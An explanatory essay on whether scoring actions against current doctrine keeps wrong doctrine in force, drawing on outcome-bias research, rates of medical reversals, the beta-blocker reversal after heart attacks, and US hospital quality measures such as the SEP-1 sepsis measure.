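# Whether grading actions against current doctrine entrenches doctrine that later proves wrong

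## What it means to grade an action against doctrine

People commonly judge a past action by its results or by whether it followed accepted procedure. Doctors, soldiers, teachers and intelligence analysts work under some mixture of the two, and developers now train AI systems with both. An old objection to judging by procedure is that if the procedure is wrong, penalizing people for departing from it may preserve the error, because departures are one way to discover it. The worry is greatest for actions meant to prevent a disaster, since these happen once and people learn little from their results.

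Doctrine here means the procedure that an authority currently prescribes for a kind of situation. Examples include a clinical guideline, a rule of engagement, and a written specification for an AI system. Doctrine can be more or less binding. In *Joint Doctrine Development System* (2012), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described military doctrine as authoritative but "requiring judgment in application", and told commanders to follow it unless they judged the circumstances exceptional. The position has been looser since 2019. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Home* page describes doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgment as paramount. But even advice becomes nearly binding when people are graded on whether they followed it.

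Process grading scores an action by whether it followed the doctrine in force at the time, while outcome grading scores what happened afterwards. A school grades process when it rates a teacher on lesson plans and clarity of delivery, and outcomes when it rates the teacher on pupils' test scores. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) use this example in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* and note that most real systems combine the two. In AI training, *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for matching a reference derivation, and *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a scoring scheme in which a coding agent earns credit for running tests under one specification and a penalty under another.

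A one-shot protective action is meant to prevent serious harm and cannot be undone or repeated under the same conditions, such as evacuating a town ahead of a flood. A deviation is any action that departs from doctrine, whatever the reason. A nurse who gives half the standard dose deviates whether she misread the chart, thought the patient too frail for the full dose, or gave the half dose because a trial assigned it to that patient. Entrenchment means that a wrong doctrine lasts longer, or does more harm before it is replaced, because graders score actions against it. If the half dose is safer, and the hospital takes five extra years to learn this because nurses lost marks for giving it, the grading has entrenched the standard dose.

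### The hospital network

An AI system guarding a hospital's computer network might see signs of an intrusion and have to decide whether to cut off part of the network. The doctrine is to isolate the suspect part at once, which is close to real advice. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells organisations in its checklist *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* to "immediately isolate" affected systems and, if several parts of the network appear affected, to take it offline at the switch.

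The rest of the case is invented. Isolating at once fails in 4% of incidents, meaning they end in serious harm, either because the intruder got through or because a ward lost a system it needed. Checking one more signal before cutting anything off would fail in 2%, but nobody has tried it, so nobody in the hospital knows that figure.

Suppose first that a grader looks only at outcomes and wants to know whether the system used the better procedure in an incident that ended well. A good ending has probability 0.98 if the system checked first and 0.96 if it isolated at once, so the success multiplies the odds that it checked first, the better procedure, by 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02. A grader who started at even odds is now 50.5% confident that it did. A failure is more informative because it halves the odds (0.02/0.04), but failures are rare under both procedures. The same ratios apply if the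 grader knows from the full log which procedure the system used and wants to learn whether that procedure fails 2% or 4% of the time. Telling the two rates apart takes roughly 1,140 incidents under each procedure by the usual standards for a clinical trial (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level).

Outcome grading also gives some decisions the wrong mark. When the system checks first, which is the better choice, it still gets a bad mark in the two incidents out of 100 that end badly. If it isolates at once, it gets a good mark in 96 incidents out of 100 despite making the worse choice.

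People grade decisions by their outcomes even when they know the risks involved. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions that stated the risks. In one, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

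Baron and Hershey accept two uses of outcomes in judging decisions. A grader who cannot see what the decision maker knew may reasonably treat a disaster as a hint of carelessness. Outcomes over a run of similar decisions also reveal the true probabilities, as repeated draws reveal the make-up of a deck of cards, but a one-time protective action provides no such run.

Even with a long run of cases, process is often much quicker to measure than outcomes. *Detecting differences in quality of care* (Mant and Hicks, 1995) compares two imaginary hospitals that each admit 450 heart-attack patients a year. If 30% of patients died in one and 29% in the other, establishing the difference would take 73 years of death records. An audit of how many patients received the treatments that trials had shown to save lives would reveal the underlying gap in care in four months.

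That comparison depends on the trials. Mant and Hicks say that monitoring a process is inappropriate where no evidence links it to better outcomes. The hospital network has no such evidence, because nobody has compared isolation with the alternative. Medical auditors have argued over this point for decades. McAuliffe (1979), in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, reports the objection that auditors who grade process assume they know which process is best, when most medical procedures lacked experimental support. He answers that uncontrolled outcomes cannot show which process is best either, since the severity of the disease and much else also affect them. If researchers need a randomized trial to show that a treatment works, an auditor reviewing charts needs one too. This is a good answer to people who want to grade on outcomes, but it doesn't show that the process is right.

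Donabedian wrote in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (2005, first published in 1966) that conformity to accepted standards has "a kind of conditional or interim validity", while outcomes remain the ultimate test. A process grade, which measures that conformity, is therefore worth having until outcomes show that the doctrine behind it is wrong.

### Three ways for doctrine to be wrong

Some doctrine is wrong from the start. In the hospital network case, isolating at once was never the better procedure, and whoever wrote the rule had no comparison to base it on.

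Other doctrine was right when it was written, but conditions have since changed. Donabedian quotes an investigator of hospital care who thought that no written standards, however carefully drawn, would be adequate in five years. Network defence doctrine probably goes out of date faster. CISA already warns that intruders may watch for signs of detection, and that isolating systems without coordination could prompt them to spread ransomware widely before the network goes down. If most intruders came to behave like that, a once-sound rule to disconnect each suspect machine immediately could become harmful.

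Doctrine can also be right on average but wrong for a group of cases that can be identified in advance. Donabedian's example is the treatment of hips dislocated from birth. Fixing the joint in a set position was considered good medicine for white patients, but it could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle. In the network, isolation might be the better choice nearly everywhere but the worse one for the segment that carries the intensive-care monitors.

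These errors need different remedies. A single good trial could expose a rule that was wrong from the start, but it would not show whether a rule still held after conditions changed. It could also miss the error in the intensive-care segment if the analysts reported only the average.

### The argument in four premises

The case that process grading entrenches error runs as follows.

1. Some doctrine is wrong, and nobody knows which part.
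2. Process grading makes agents conform to doctrine.
3. People find errors in doctrine largely through deviations from it.
4. The correction lost in this way outweighs the harm that conformity prevents.

Few people would dispute that some doctrine is wrong, since randomized trials have often overturned established medical practices. Not knowing which part is wrong matters as much as the error itself, because if the authority knew, it could amend that part and go on grading.

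In an experiment reported in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people make predictions from several imperfect cues. People who had to answer for their process followed the rules too closely, while those who had to answer for results strayed too far from them. The size of the problem depended on the group's norms, how good the prescribed rule was and how much of the task was chance. In a 2014 chapter, Patil and colleagues suggest that one reason people conform is that they can defend themselves when a case goes badly by saying they followed standard practice.

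Many older experiments seem to point the other way, with process accountability producing more careful thought and better-calibrated judgments. The same chapter explains why these results may not carry over. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedure the evaluators favoured, so the safest course was to think hard and prepare a broad defence. A worker with a written procedure can take the easier course of following it. This explanation seems right, and it narrows the premise, since asking people to justify their reasoning need not make them conform, though scoring them against a checklist probably does.

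The claim about deviations is harder to assess, partly because it is ambiguous. If every guard system isolates at once, the hospital's records will eventually give a precise estimate of the 4% failure rate but no data on checking first. Somebody has to check first for anybody to learn that it is better, but that could be a researcher with permission. The 2012 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, required commanders who ran experiments during training exercises to tell trainees and evaluators which departures from doctrine were part of the experiment. If such planned departures count as deviations, the claim is close to a truism, and process grading need not threaten them, because graders can exempt them. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that a good deal of correction comes from unauthorised departures.

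A single outcome is weak evidence about a procedure, which is a problem both for outcome grading and for the argument that grading against doctrine entrenches wrong doctrine. If one system checks first, contrary to doctrine, and succeeds, its success shows almost nothing about whether checking first is better. Unauthorised departures can reveal a better procedure only if someone records and pools a great many of them, or if they provide evidence other than success rates, for instance by showing why the doctrine fails.

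The last premise depends on whether deviations prevent more failures than they cause, which made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year, and that without process grading the guard systems would deviate in 50 of them. In five of the 50 they use the better check, which fails 2% of the time. In the other 45 they use worse improvisations, which fail 8% of the time. The deviations then produce 3.7 expected failures, 1.7 more than the 2 that isolation would have produced. Replacing the doctrine with the better check one year sooner would prevent 20 failures, so the deviations reduce expected failures overall if they have more than about a one-in-twelve chance of bringing the change forward by a year. Even that chance may be hard to reach, because the evidence for the change consists of only five incidents.

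### Entrenchment and other reasons why doctrine lasts

Wrong doctrine can survive for a long time without grading. The 2014 chapter by Patil and colleagues describes how newcomers learn a practice as "the way things are done" until it becomes automatic, and how organisations keep using procedures that a changing world has made obsolete. Doctrine can also persist because a supplier profits from the tool that does the isolating, or because there is too little evidence to test it. A hospital with a dozen suspected intrusions a year would need 95 years to collect 1,140 of them under even one procedure, whether or not anyone graded the responses.

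How long a bad rule has lasted is therefore poor evidence that grading entrenched it, even where graders enforced it. Showing entrenchment would require evidence that the same doctrine, equally wrong and equally hard to test, lasted longer where people lost marks for departing from it than where they did not.

Grading can also do harm even if it doesn't keep a wrong doctrine in force any longer. Suppose that without grading, guard systems would isolate at once in 60% of 1,000 incidents a year and check first in the rest, and that grading raises the figure to 95%. The additional 350 isolations cause seven more failures a year for as long as the rule stands. This form of entrenchment requires only a wrong doctrine and agents who conform to it, so it would occur even if no one had ever learned anything from deviations.

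## How often established medical doctrine is reversed

Medicine offers the best evidence on how much doctrine is wrong, because researchers often run randomized trials of practices that doctors already use. When a trial finds that an established practice is no better than the one it replaced, or no better than doing less, researchers call the result a reversal.

### Counts of reversals

The largest count of reversals comes from Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They searched JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 original articles that reported a randomized trial of a medical practice. Two reviewers classified each practice as novel or established and each result as positive, negative or inconclusive. A practice was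 established if doctors used it regularly outside trials. A result was generally negative if the trial missed its main endpoint or failed to show that the practice beat an older or lesser one. There were 415 candidate reversals, meaning established practices with negative results. The team then looked for systematic reviews, which assess all the research on a question together. They dropped 19 candidates that a review contradicted and counted the other 396 as reversals.

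Of the 3,017 randomized trials from these journals, 396 (13%) reported reversals. But 1,373 of the trials tested novel practices, which cannot be reversed because doctors have not yet adopted them. Among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, the reversal rate was 24%. This figure is more relevant to the premise that some doctrine is wrong, because it measures how often established practices failed when researchers tested them.

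Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, or 53%. Reviews were inconclusive for another 109, and the team found no review for the remaining 78. Among the original candidates, reviews that reached a conclusion agreed with the trial in 209 of 228 cases. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because a review counted as confirmation only if it included the trial in question. Counting only the confirmed reversals gives a more cautious estimate of 13% of the trials of established practice.

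In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) found 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 that tested an established practice. The practice failed in 146 of them (40%) and held up in 138 (38%), and the other 79 were inconclusive. Reversals were less common in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers leading oncology journals from 2009 to 2018, lists 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practice (13%).

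It is unclear why the rate ranges from 13% to 40%. Some of the gap may arise because Prasad and colleagues reviewed all original articles, not just randomized trials. The choice of journal also seems to matter. In the 2019 count, reversals made up 8.6% of original articles in NEJM, 5.3% in JAMA and 4.3% in the Lancet. The same team applied the same definitions to all three, so the difference probably reflects what each journal receives and publishes more than how much of medicine is wrong.

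### Why none of these is the error rate of doctrine

Most trials of established practice start from somebody's doubt, because trials are expensive and an ethics committee is unlikely to let anyone withhold a treatment that every doctor trusts. The practices tested are therefore not a random sample. Suppose researchers test a share *t* of all practices and find that a share *r* of those are wrong. The error rate of doctrine as a whole is then *rt* + *u*(1 − *t*), where *u* is the error rate among untested practices. If *r* is 24% and *t* is 10% (a made-up figure), the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.4%, if every untested practice is sound, to 92.4%, if none is, though neither extreme is believable. If researchers have any skill at spotting doubtful practices, *u* is lower than *r*, but counts of reversals don't show how much lower.

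Editors also choose which trials to publish. Those at leading journals like surprising results, and a trial that overturns a familiar treatment is more surprising than one that confirms it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editors' choices could have affected their list.

The word "reversal" also covers both practices that do harm and practices that simply don't help. In one trial on the list, doctors gave thigh-length compression stockings to about half of some 2,500 stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots were about as common with the stockings (10%) as without (10.5%), but adverse events rose from 1% to 5%. In a trial of hip protectors for elderly people, also on the list, there were 18 fractures among the 276 people who received them and 20 among the 285 who did not.

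Other reversed doctrines may not have been wrong. A trial of yearly mammograms from about age 40 followed 160,921 women for more than ten years. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. This result is more consistent with a substantial benefit than with no benefit, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, so it counts as a reversal.

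Each entry on the list is a trial, so the same practice can appear more than once. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail are about bypass surgery on a beating heart. A practice also counted as established if it was in regular use, so some of the reversed practices may have been habits that no guideline prescribed.

*Evidence reversals in primary care research* (Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, 2021) started with trial findings rather than established practices and found far fewer reversals. It checked the findings of 408 randomized trials published from 2002 to 2005 against a medical reference work in 2019, and only 35 (9%) had been overturned. In 17 of those, a treatment that had looked no better than the alternative later proved superior. For example, a 2003 trial in 184 children found that the steroid dexamethasone did nothing important for a sore throat,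 but six years later a pooled analysis of eight trials found that such drugs brought relief about six hours sooner. Counts of reversals among established practices cannot include this kind of error, because they start with treatments that doctors already give.

Ruchon and colleagues offer two plausible reasons why their rate is so much lower than Prasad's. Their trials came from a service that selects studies for sound methods and for outcomes that matter to patients, whereas Prasad's group studied practices that doctors had adopted without good evidence. A third reason, which they list as a limitation, is that they counted findings nobody had re-examined as stable, so the 9% is closer to a minimum.

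The same problem affects studies of how long official recommendations last. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 11 guidelines that the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published between 1998 and 2007, and looked up each Class I recommendation in the next edition. Class I is the top grade and means that doctors should carry out the procedure or treatment. Of the 619 recommendations, the next edition kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9%, and left out 11%. The share kept ranged from 15% to 94% across guidelines. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring doctrine in the strict sense, because every item was an official instruction. But guideline writers may drop a recommendation because it has become too obvious to state, or keep one for decades because nobody has retested it.

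### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

For decades, doctors were advised to give beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, to people who had had a heart attack. *Bêtabloquants et infarctus du myocarde* (FZores, 2025), a cardiologist's account of the evidence, traces the practice to a large 1982 trial and a 1999 analysis of 82 randomized trials with more than 50,000 patients. In that analysis, the drugs cut deaths by 23% in the two years after a heart attack.

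After a heart attack, doctors now quickly reopen the blocked artery and prescribe statins and stronger anti-clotting drugs, none of which was routine during the early trials. Researchers were already asking in the 1999 analysis what place beta-blockers would have once doctors could dissolve clots. In patients whose hearts still pump normally, the attack has probably left less scarring, and so less risk of the dangerous heart rhythms that beta-blockers help to prevent. Cardiovascular Business' *Beta-blockers do not benefit heart attack patients with a normal LVEF* reports this explanation from the team that ran the largest recent analysis.

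"LVEF" in that title stands for left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. In these trials, 50% or more counts as normal and 40–49% as mildly reduced.

Three large trials have compared beta-blockers with no beta-blockers under modern care, each with a median follow-up of about three and a half years. REDUCE-AMI enrolled 5,020 patients with a normal ejection fraction, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Randomized Evaluation of Decreased Usage of Beta-Blockers After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2024). REBOOT enrolled 8,505 patients in Spain and Italy and reported in 2025. Cardiovascular Business' *Beta blockers ‘have no effect’ on heart attack patients* gives its results. BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which reported at the same time, combined a Norwegian and a Danish trial with 5,574 patients in total. The American College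 of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β* gives its results in detail.

Researchers then pooled the individual patient records from these trials and a smaller one. The American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research* gives the results for patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and its *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025) gives those for the 17,801 patients with a normal ejection fraction.

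| Study | Ejection fraction | Outcome counted | With beta-blocker | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI | 50% or more | Death or new heart attack | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| REBOOT | Above 40% | Death, new heart attack or hospital stay for heart failure | 316 patients (7.5%) | 307 patients (7.3%) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK | 40% or more | Death or major cardiovascular event | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| Pooled, five trials | 50% or more | Death, new heart attack or heart failure | 8.1% | 8.3% |
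| Pooled, four trials | 40–49% | Death, new heart attack or heart failure | 10.7% | 14.4% |

REDUCE-AMI and REBOOT found no benefit from beta-blockers. In REDUCE-AMI, however, 18% of the beta-blocker group had stopped taking the drug after about a year and 14% of the comparison group were taking one, which would have made any real difference between the groups look smaller.

BETAMI-DANBLOCK did find a benefit, which came from fewer heart attacks (5.0% of patients with the drugs and 6.7% without), while deaths hardly differed (4.2% and 4.4%). The trial included a larger share of patients with weakened hearts than REBOOT, but that probably does not explain most of the disagreement between the two. In the pooled data, about 15% of its patients had an ejection fraction of 40–49%, against 12% in REBOOT. Even if that 15% had the full 3.7-point benefit in the last row of the table, they would account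 for only about 0.6 of the trial's 2.1-point difference. This estimate is crude because the outcomes are not quite the same. Chance is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, and so is the broader outcome that BETAMI-DANBLOCK counted. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking the drug, although that was true of REBOOT as well.

The pooled analysis *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* reports 335 deaths with beta-blockers and 326 without. The confidence interval for the effect on deaths runs from 11% fewer to 21% more, which rules out a reduction as large as the 23% in the old trials. A small effect on heart attacks remains possible, since there were 360 with the drugs and 407 without, and the interval runs from 23% fewer to 3% more.

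The rule to give everyone a beta-blocker after a heart attack therefore seems to have been right when doctors adopted it, and later became wrong for most of the people it covered. REBOOT excluded patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or below, and 88% of the patients it included had a normal one. The drugs still cut the combined risk of death, heart attack and heart failure by about a quarter in patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and the investigators regard the benefit below 40% as established. REBOOT's main result was an average over all its patients, which on its own could have led doctors to withdraw the drugs from people who need them.

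This reversal also shows that an error in doctrine can be mild. REBOOT's lead investigator said that more than 80% of patients with uncomplicated heart attacks were leaving hospital on beta-blockers, so many people were taking them for little or no benefit, but the drugs do not seem to have killed them. Howard (2026), in *After a heart attack, beta-blockers are often a lifelong medicine*, lists side effects such as fatigue and dizziness, and puts the cost at around $20 a month or less. Howard also describes a Korean trial of more than 2,500 people who had been stable on the drugs for at least a year after a heart attack. Among those assigned to stop, 58 died, had another heart attack or were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 74 of those who continued.

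Official advice has changed unevenly. Howard reports that a 2023 US guideline on chronic heart disease stopped recommending long-term beta-blockers for patients who had not had a heart attack in the past year. The 2025 US guideline on acute care still gave the drugs its strongest class of recommendation after a heart attack. Its writers had REDUCE-AMI's results but not REBOOT's, according to Rossello, Sánchez and colleagues in *Effect of beta blocker withholding or withdrawal after myocardial infarction*. European cardiologists had put the recommendation for patients with a normal ejection fraction one step lower, in Class IIa, according to the British Cardiovascular Society's *B-blockers in patients post MI with preserved EF*.

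In January 2026, *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (2026), a further analysis of REBOOT, still described current guidelines as recommending beta blockers regardless of ejection fraction. By July, Guetta (2026) was reporting in *After a Heart Attack*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, that both new guidelines and new studies cast doubt on the drugs for stable patients with normal heart function.

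### Which recommendations fall

Guideline writers usually label each recommendation with the strength of its evidence, and this label predicts whether the recommendation will be kept. Neuman and colleagues found that the next edition of a guideline kept 90.5% of top-grade recommendations based on several randomized trials, 81% of those based on a single trial or observational data, and 74% of those based on expert opinion. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, they estimated that recommendations in either of the two weaker groups had roughly three times the odds of losing their top grade or being dropped, compared with those based on several trials.

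Part of the reason is surely that several trials are more likely than a committee to get the answer right. But strong evidence also makes a recommendation harder to change, whether or not the recommendation is still correct. The American College of Cardiology (2014), in its commentary on the study, notes that a recommendation supported by several trials is unlikely to change until several more contradict it, whereas one based on opinion can change when opinion does. A recommendation can also be left out without being refuted. NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014) reports that, in the best-supported group, the next edition left out 5.7% and downgraded or reversed only 3.8%.

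Most cardiology doctrine lacks the strongest evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers 76 European and American guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with nearly 11,000 recommendations. Only 14% of the recommendations had the highest level of evidence, 46% rested on expert opinion, and the share with the highest level did not grow over the 12 years. Cardiology is one of the most heavily studied fields in medicine, so the evidence in other fields may well be weaker.

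These findings support the premise that some doctrine is wrong, but they qualify the claim that nobody knows which part. An authority that records the evidence for its rules can tell that rules based on opinion are more likely to be reversed than rules based on several trials, even if it cannot predict which individual rules will be reversed.

The label describes the evidence as it stood when researchers collected it, so it is less help with rules that have gone out of date. The advice on beta-blockers was backed by 82 trials, but it failed for most patients once treatment had changed. Ruchon and colleagues give aspirin as another example. For decades doctors recommended it to prevent a first heart attack. Then smoking declined and heart disease became less common. Aspirin worked as before, but because patients were at lower risk, the bleeding it causes came to outweigh the heart attacks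 it could prevent.

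## What happened when clinicians were scored on guidelines that failed

Hospitals are a good place to check whether grading people against doctrine keeps wrong doctrine in force. Since the early 2000s, American and British health authorities have scored hospitals and doctors on following guidelines, and trials have since contradicted some of those guidelines. These scores, called adherence measures, track how often a hospital or clinician carries out a prescribed step, and they are published or tied to payment. The cases below bear on whether clinicians did what the scores rewarded, and on whether scoring made a failed practice last longer.

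### From recommendation to payment

Guidelines usually leave doctors some discretion. A guideline on pneumonia might tell them to give antibiotics promptly. To turn this into a measure, somebody has to define who counts as a pneumonia patient, when timing starts and how long "promptly" is. The measure might be the share of patients admitted with pneumonia who got a first dose within four hours of arriving. A doctor who waits five hours because the X-ray is unclear may have followed the guideline, but fails the measure.

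In the United States, the organisation that writes such a specification, called its steward, submits it to a panel of outside experts for endorsement. The nonprofit National Quality Forum (NQF) ran these panels for years, and the research organisation Battelle runs them now. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance programme for older people, then decides by regulation whether to use the measure. CMS does not have to follow expert advice. In January 2026, 65% of an advisory committee voted against recommending a new measure of blood clots after surgery, and CMS adopted it anyway, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a trade association's summary of the current rules.

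Payment can depend on a measure in two ways. Under pay-for-reporting, a hospital must submit its figures, good or bad, or lose a quarter of its annual price increase. In fiscal year 2027, that means an increase of 1.5% instead of 2.3%. Under pay-for-performance, CMS withholds 2% of every hospital's base payments, about $1.9 billion in total, and redistributes it according to the hospitals' scores. Payments are adjusted about two years after the care is given, so what hospitals do in 2026 affects their payments in 2028.

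Esposito, Selker and Salem (2015), in *Quantity Over Quality*, call a performance measure a mandate because it affects a hospital's income and reputation. They argue that authorities sometimes turn a guideline into a measure before there is good evidence for it. Their two main examples are beta-blockers before surgery and tight control of blood sugar in intensive care.

### Four practices that trials contradicted

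**Beta-blockers before surgery.** In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans stopped a trial called DECREASE early because beta-blockers seemed to be saving many surgical patients. In the United States, the National Quality Forum put the practice on a list of 30 safe practices, and the Surgical Care Improvement Project, a national set of hospital measures, made it a quality measure. Then in 2008 a trial called POISE, with more than 8,000 patients, found that the drugs prevented some heart attacks but caused strokes and raised the death rate from 2.3% to 3.1%. European guidelines kept giving the practice their strongest recommendation. In September 2012 Poldermans's former employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, reported scientific misconduct in the DECREASE trials. In 2013 a pooled analysis of other trials, with over 10,000 patients, found that starting the drugs before surgery increased deaths.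 In 2014, six years after POISE, the European guideline advised against starting them for low- and intermediate-risk operations.

Esposito and colleagues suggest that the Surgical Care Improvement Project's measure may have caused deaths, but it was narrower than the guideline's advice. It covered only patients who were already taking beta-blockers when they arrived, and recorded whether they stayed on them. POISE enrolled patients who were not taking the drugs, so the measure did not reward the practice that POISE found harmful. The six years were therefore a delay in the guideline.

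A 2001 trial in one surgical intensive care unit found that keeping patients' blood sugar close to normal with insulin saved lives. In 2007 and 2008, American diabetes organisations recommended tight control for critically ill patients in general. In the NICE-SUGAR trial of about 6,100 patients, published in March 2009, 27.5% of those under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of those under looser control. The diabetes organisations relaxed their advice within three months, and the American College of Physicians advised against tight control in 2011.

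The hospital measure was again less strict than the doctrine, requiring heart surgery patients to have a morning blood sugar of no more than 200 milligrams per decilitre. In NICE-SUGAR, the tight-control group aimed for 81 to 108 and the comparison group for 180 or less. A hospital that used the comparison group's safer target for everyone would usually have passed, so the trial gave no reason to change the measure.

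**Antibiotics within four hours.** With pneumonia, the scoring itself was the problem. Studies of Medicare records had linked a first dose within four hours to slightly fewer deaths, and CMS scored hospitals on meeting that limit. But doctors often cannot tell that soon whether a breathless patient has pneumonia or another condition, such as heart failure. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia in 2003 and 2005. The share who got antibiotics within four hours rose from 54% to 66%, while the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76% to 59%. Comparing two years in one place cannot rule out other causes, but we would expect this result if doctors were treating patients before diagnosing them. The limit was raised to six hours in 2007, and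 CMS dropped the measure in 2012.

**Blood sugar in diabetes.** The HbA1c test reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. In the ACCORD trial, 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease aimed for an HbA1c either below 6% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. In February 2008 the investigators stopped the intensive treatment, which aimed for below 6%, because 257 people in that group had died, compared with 203 in the other group. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which scores American health plans, had been counting results below 7% as good control. Its 2009 measures added a threshold of 8% for everyone and kept the 7% threshold only for a group that excluded older patients and those with heart disease.

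In Britain, by contrast, the scheme that pays family doctors for performance tightened its threshold from 7.5% to 7% in April 2009, more than a year after ACCORD stopped, and did not return to 7.5% until 2011. Doctors could exempt individual patients from the count, which limited the damage. A doctor who kept patients in the range where fewer of them died in ACCORD would have failed both countries' measures, although ACCORD did not test a target of 7% and so did not strictly refute either one.

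### The American sepsis measure

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States. The national measure for treating it, known as SEP-1, goes back to a single-hospital trial that Emanuel Rivers and colleagues ran at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit and published in 2001. For the first six hours, doctors followed a protocol called early goal-directed therapy. They gave fluids until the pressure in a large vein near the heart reached a set range, then drugs to raise blood pressure, and then blood transfusions and a heart stimulant if the blood returning to the heart carried too little oxygen. According to REBEL EM's *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality* (2026), an emergency physicians' review, the protocol cut deaths in hospital by 16 percentage points, which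 is a very large effect for any treatment.

The hospital's parent organisation became the steward of a measure based on the protocol. By its own account, it submitted the measure in 2007 and won approval in 2013. One required item was a central line, a catheter threaded into a large vein, which doctors needed to take the protocol's pressure and oxygen readings.

In March 2014 the ProCESS trial, with 1,351 patients at 31 American hospitals, found that the protocol saved no more lives than usual care. Less than three months later, an NQF committee narrowly voted to remove the central line from the measure. Henry Ford Health Systems (2014) objected in a letter that June, pointing out that ProCESS supplied only 3% of the patients in 49 studies of such protocols, and that those studies together showed 44% lower odds of death with the protocol. It also argued that more than half of the patients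 outside the protocol group had received central lines anyway, and that high-volume hospitals in a trial were not very representative of the other 4,500 or so in the country.

The 3% figure is weak evidence because most of the other studies were not randomized, and many uncontrolled comparisons don't outweigh a good trial. The argument about usual care is better. Guidelines had been promoting parts of the protocol since 2004, and about 20% of the ProCESS patients died, less than half the historical rate. If ordinary doctors had already adopted the useful parts, such as spotting sepsis early and giving antibiotics fast, a trial could no longer detect their benefit. But that argument supports only those parts of the protocol, not the central line requirement the committee was voting on.

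According to NQF, the committee settled on a compromise among the steward and two medical societies that made the central line optional and let doctors reassess patients by other means. Two more large trials, ARISE and ProMISe, then found no benefit from the protocol either.

CMS adopted the revised measure nationally in October 2015, at first for reporting only. Within three hours of recognising severe sepsis, doctors must measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate must also get at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight (2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram person). Sicker patients require further steps within six hours. The score is all-or-nothing, so a patient who gets everything except the second lactate test counts as a failure.

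### What the sepsis measure changed

Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) provide the best test of the policy as a whole in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*. They examined the records of 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 American hospitals, from two years before SEP-1 until two years after. They identified patients by fixed clinical signs rather than diagnosis codes, to avoid counting milder cases as hospitals became more alert to sepsis.

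Lactate testing rose from 62% of patients before SEP-1 to 78% afterwards. It was already rising, and the researchers found an extra jump when the measure came in only in a simpler model that assumed the underlying trend stayed the same. Use of the strongest antibiotics also rose, but no faster than before. The share of patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice was almost the same before SEP-1 (20.3%) and afterwards (20.4%). Deaths in hospital alone fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, which would have looked like a success, but discharges to hospices rose by about as much.

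Hospitals seem to have complied most with the easy requirements. An alert or a standard order form can add a blood test to thousands of admissions within weeks, and Rhee and colleagues note that lactate tests alone are unlikely to save lives. Their study, however, has no data on fluids, the most disputed requirement, and it counted tests and antibiotics given within 24 hours, although the measure allows only three hours. It also ends in 2017, before CMS began publishing each hospital's score in July 2018.

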